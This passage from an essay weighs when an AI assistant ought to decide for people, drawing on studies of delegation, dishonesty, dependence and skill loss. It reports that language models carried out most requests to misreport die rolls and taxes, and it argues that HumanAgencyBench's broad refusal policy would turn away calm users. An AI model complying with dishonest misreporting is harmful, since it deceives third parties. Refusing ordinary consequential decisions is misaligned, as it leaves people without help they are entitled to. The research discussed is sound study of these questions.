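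The opposing answer is that some decisions must remain the person's own, whatever they ask. Its defenders can point out that comparing the drawbacks of deciding and delegating leaves out part of what some decisions are worth. Ana and Tom presumably want the guest to come because the guest wants to be there. If software made the guest's choice, the same person would come, but Ana and Tom might feel they had received something less. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit grant that people often think it important to face a decision even when another strategy would produce a better outcome.

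*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, argues that people must discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgement for the user's risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. This objection is stronger when an assistant decides whether a friendship still matters than when it chooses a flight.

A third answer is that the assistant should recommend an option as firmly as it honestly can, but leave the final decision to the person. It might write, "I think you should go. You've been talking about Ana all month, and you can afford the flight. Shall I send this reply?" This spares the guest nearly all the work. It also gives them a chance to find out that they don't want to go, because they may feel disappointed when they read the reply.

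Leaving the commitment to the guest has a drawback, though. Someone who asks another party to decide may mainly want to avoid being the one who said no, and they can't avoid it if they have to press "send". Among the bereaved parents Botti and colleagues interviewed, only those who had made the decision themselves spoke of guilt.

### Moral decisions

The argument from autonomy is weakest when a decision could harm someone else, because a person can't consent for the people it would harm. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied what people ask machines to do when dishonesty pays. In their first experiment, 597 people saw ten die rolls in private and earned a cent for every point they reported, so reporting a 2 as a 6 earned an extra four cents.

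The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four conditions. Some reported the rolls themselves. The rest instructed a machine to do it by writing a rule for each number, choosing a set of examples to train the machine on, or setting a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How the person reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | about 95% |
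| Through explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through training examples | about 50% |
| Through a goal set on a dial | about 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, those in the machine conditions could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make people feel less guilty about cheating, because they don't have to state the lie explicitly. The conditions also differed in other ways; for example, setting a dial just short of full accuracy seems a milder offence than giving a rule that turns every 2 into a 6. But the main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

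The results are less alarming when people write instructions in ordinary language, as they usually do with an assistant. About a quarter of the instructions that 390 people wrote this way asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a version about tax, where cheating reduced a donation to the Red Cross, people did ask machines to declare slightly less of their income than they asked human agents to declare (82.9% compared with 85.0%).

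The larger difference was in how the agents responded. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die game and about 60% in the tax game. Developers have since replaced all four models, and current ones may behave differently. The most effective warning explicitly forbade misreporting and came at the end of the user's instructions, so it had to be written for the particular task.

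Suppose a traveller whose suitcase has gone missing tells an assistant, "Get as much out of the airline as you can." The assistant could do this by claiming for a camera that was never in the suitcase, and the traveller could truthfully say that they never asked for a lie. That is a reason to refuse the goal as stated, but the assistant can still handle the claim by asking what was in the suitcase and claiming only for that. If it shows the traveller the claim before sending it, the traveller can't truthfully say later that they didn't know what was in it.

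Köbis and colleagues similarly advise against designs that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret them. They also recommend always giving people the option to do the task themselves. In the experiments with written instructions, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do it themselves next time.

Some people hand over moral choices that bring them no profit. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked people to choose between two charitable donations, one providing a mosquito net for one child and the other vitamin A supplements for seven. Depending on their group, participants could delegate the choice to an AI or to another participant. In a first study of 800 people, mainly students, 17% of those offered an AI delegated, compared with 7% of those offered a human. In a larger study in Germany and the United States,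 the shares were 28% and 18%.

This seems to contradict Bigman and Gray's finding that people are averse to machines making moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people's attitudes change when they must make the decision themselves. In the larger study, people delegated to the AI more often when the donation was real (30%) than when it was hypothetical (26%), but they delegated to a human less often (16% when real, 21% when hypothetical). People who delegated also reported feeling less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI.

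Having the option to delegate may even affect what people believe about AI. Hüholt and Szech asked all participants in the larger study how well an AI could make such decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Possible delegate | Real donation | Hypothetical donation |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.81 | 2.63 |
| Another participant | 2.47 | 2.47 |

They interpret this as self-justification, in which people who want to avoid a real decision convince themselves that the machine is fit to make it. That is plausible, but the difference between 2.81 and 2.63 is small, and both averages are below the middle of the scale. Participants may also have taken the offer of an AI as a sign that the researchers considered it competent.

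The AI was a neural network trained to imitate the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, but the researchers didn't tell participants how it worked. In the first study, the most common reason for delegating to it, given in 44% of cases, was that it would make a better decision.

This is a reason for an assistant to question people's confidence in it, but not much of a reason to refuse such requests, because none of it shows that the delegated donations did less good. If the guest says, "You'd judge this better than I would," the assistant can reply that it has no special insight into what the guest owes a friend, and then give its opinion if the guest still wants one.

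Hüholt and Szech also cite the philosophers John Danaher and Shannon Vallor, who worry that leaving many moral choices to AI could, over time, weaken people's ability to make them. An experiment with a single donation can't test for this long-term effect.

### Dependence and regret

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of harm from reliance on AI in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They checked whether the AI might distort someone's beliefs about reality, make value judgements for them, or take over actions that ought to express their values. A small model first removed conversations where none of these was likely, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three.

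A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so these ratings mostly measure the *potential* for harm. In the ratings for actions, a person who hands over many decisions in different areas of life counts as a severe case, whether or not the results suit them. The study can't show that delegating is harmful, because its measure of risk partly consists of delegating.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), and the other two kinds each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. These figures are approximate. In tests, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which still allows considerable disagreement on a four-level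 scale.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had led to actual harm. In about one conversation in 5,600, someone appeared to have acted against their own values on the AI's guidance. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent romantic interests, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, and the summary of these cases includes phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition."

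The researchers gauged how people felt at the time from more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a larger share of thumbs up than average. But the share was well below average where people showed signs of having acted against their values. It was still above average where people had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

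A good rating is weak evidence that someone will be glad they let an assistant decide. The favourable and unfavourable ratings came from different conversations, and nobody asked the same people twice, so the ratings don't show that people generally enjoy delegating and regret it later. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the good ratings might reflect a lasting wish to defer, and they don't consider deference harmful in itself.

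The rate of regret is also hard to interpret. It is probably too low, because someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to tell Claude. But there is no comparison with people who wrote their own messages, and many people regret messages they wrote without help.

These cases are a problem for the idea that an assistant can recommend firmly as long as the person makes the commitment. The people who regretted their messages had sent them themselves and could have changed every word, but many followed the wording they were given. Having the final say may protect people very little once they are used to accepting an assistant's suggestions. Claude might have helped more by asking a question before writing anything, such as "What do you want her to understand?", than by giving them a chance to review the result.

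Dependence is also hard to see in a single request. Some of the people who relied most on Claude asked it things like whether to shower or eat first. Refusing to answer would be unkind, and the answer can hardly do any harm. The harm, if there is any, comes from asking before almost every action, and an assistant that sees one conversation at a time may not notice the habit. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with users periodically. An assistant could answer the question about the shower and, at a calmer moment, ask whether the person would like help managing with fewer questions.

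The case for declining is stronger when someone in a crisis asks for a drastic decision. Potential and actual harm were both more common in conversations where people seemed vulnerable. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the person's other sources of support had collapsed. If someone in that state asks Claude whether to cut off their last friend, a verdict could lead them to lose the only other person who might help. Sharma and colleagues think safety should come before empowerment in an acute crisis. The assistant can postpone the decision about the friend while helping with whatever is urgent.

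That exception is much narrower than the one HumanAgencyBench assumes, which is that people shouldn't rely on current models for any consequential decision in a single exchange. A model following that policy would turn away many people who are calm, informed and tired of thinking about two job offers. The rates of severe cases and visible regret don't justify that, even if the true rates are several times higher.

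### Loss of skill

People who delegate a task may also fail to learn how to do it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a programming library none of them had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

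The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27, a difference of about two grades. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because those without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent so long writing to it, in one case up to six minutes on a single question.

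Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
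| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The programmers who did best had also let the assistant write their code, so people may be able to delegate a task and still learn from it. But there were only two of them, and nobody assigned people to these groups, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more curious or more able. People who kept asking the assistant to fix their work scored worst and took the longest.

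The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the study did not measure what people remember a month later. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from "never-skilling", in which a novice never becomes good. Shen and Tamkin's results are evidence for never-skilling, because their participants were learning something new.

Whether a lost skill matters depends on what the person needs it for. Sharma and colleagues, for example, don't consider people disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. Someone who flies once a year can likewise let an assistant choose every flight without learning how fares work, and can learn later if they want to choose for themselves.

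For most adults, then, the risk to their skills is a reason to warn them, not to refuse. A programmer who says, "Just make it work," may be in a hurry or may never plan to use Trio again. The assistant can write the code and offer to explain it. If the programmer has said they are trying to learn, writing all the code without explanation would work against that goal, so the assistant should ask whether they want to learn today or just get working code.

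When other people's safety depends on a person's skill, an employer or a regulator has good reason to require practice, even if the person would rather delegate. Shen and Tamkin were concerned about engineers who will have to supervise code written by AI, and an engineer who can't find the errors in that code puts its users at risk. People who keep the final say over an assistant's recommendations face the same problem, because they can reject a bad recommendation only if they know enough to recognise it.

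### What evidence can't settle

Suppose the guest is calm, knows the risks, isn't harming anyone, and can take back control at any time. They want the assistant to decide whether they go to this wedding and to every party after it. Researchers could follow such people for years and measure their happiness, friendships and regrets. If these people turned out miserable, even supporters of accepting such requests would have reason to warn the next person who asks.

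Even if people who handed over their decisions turned out to be content, the disagreement would remain, because the two sides disagree about whether contentment is enough. Someone who follows Sunstein could say that these people had arranged their lives as they wished and that nobody else was entitled to object. Someone who thinks certain decisions must stay with the person could reply that their lives were pleasant but not fully their own.

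The coin is a useful test of both views. Few people think a friend must stop the guest from flipping a coin about the wedding, so it is hard to see why the guest may leave the decision to chance but not to an assistant that has read the invitation. One possible reason is that a coin doesn't favour any way of living. An assistant's choices depend on its training, and the same model may advise millions of people. Sharma and colleagues cite studies in which using AI made people's ideas or writing more alike. If a model's training led it to favour quiet weekends, many parties might have slightly fewer guests, though no single guest would have been wronged.

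An assistant also can't do some things for a person, even if everyone agrees that it may try. Suppose the guest has quarrelled with Tom and asks the assistant to decide whether to forgive him. The assistant can recommend forgiveness and write a gracious message, but it should first tell the guest that if they're still angry after sending it, they haven't forgiven Tom.
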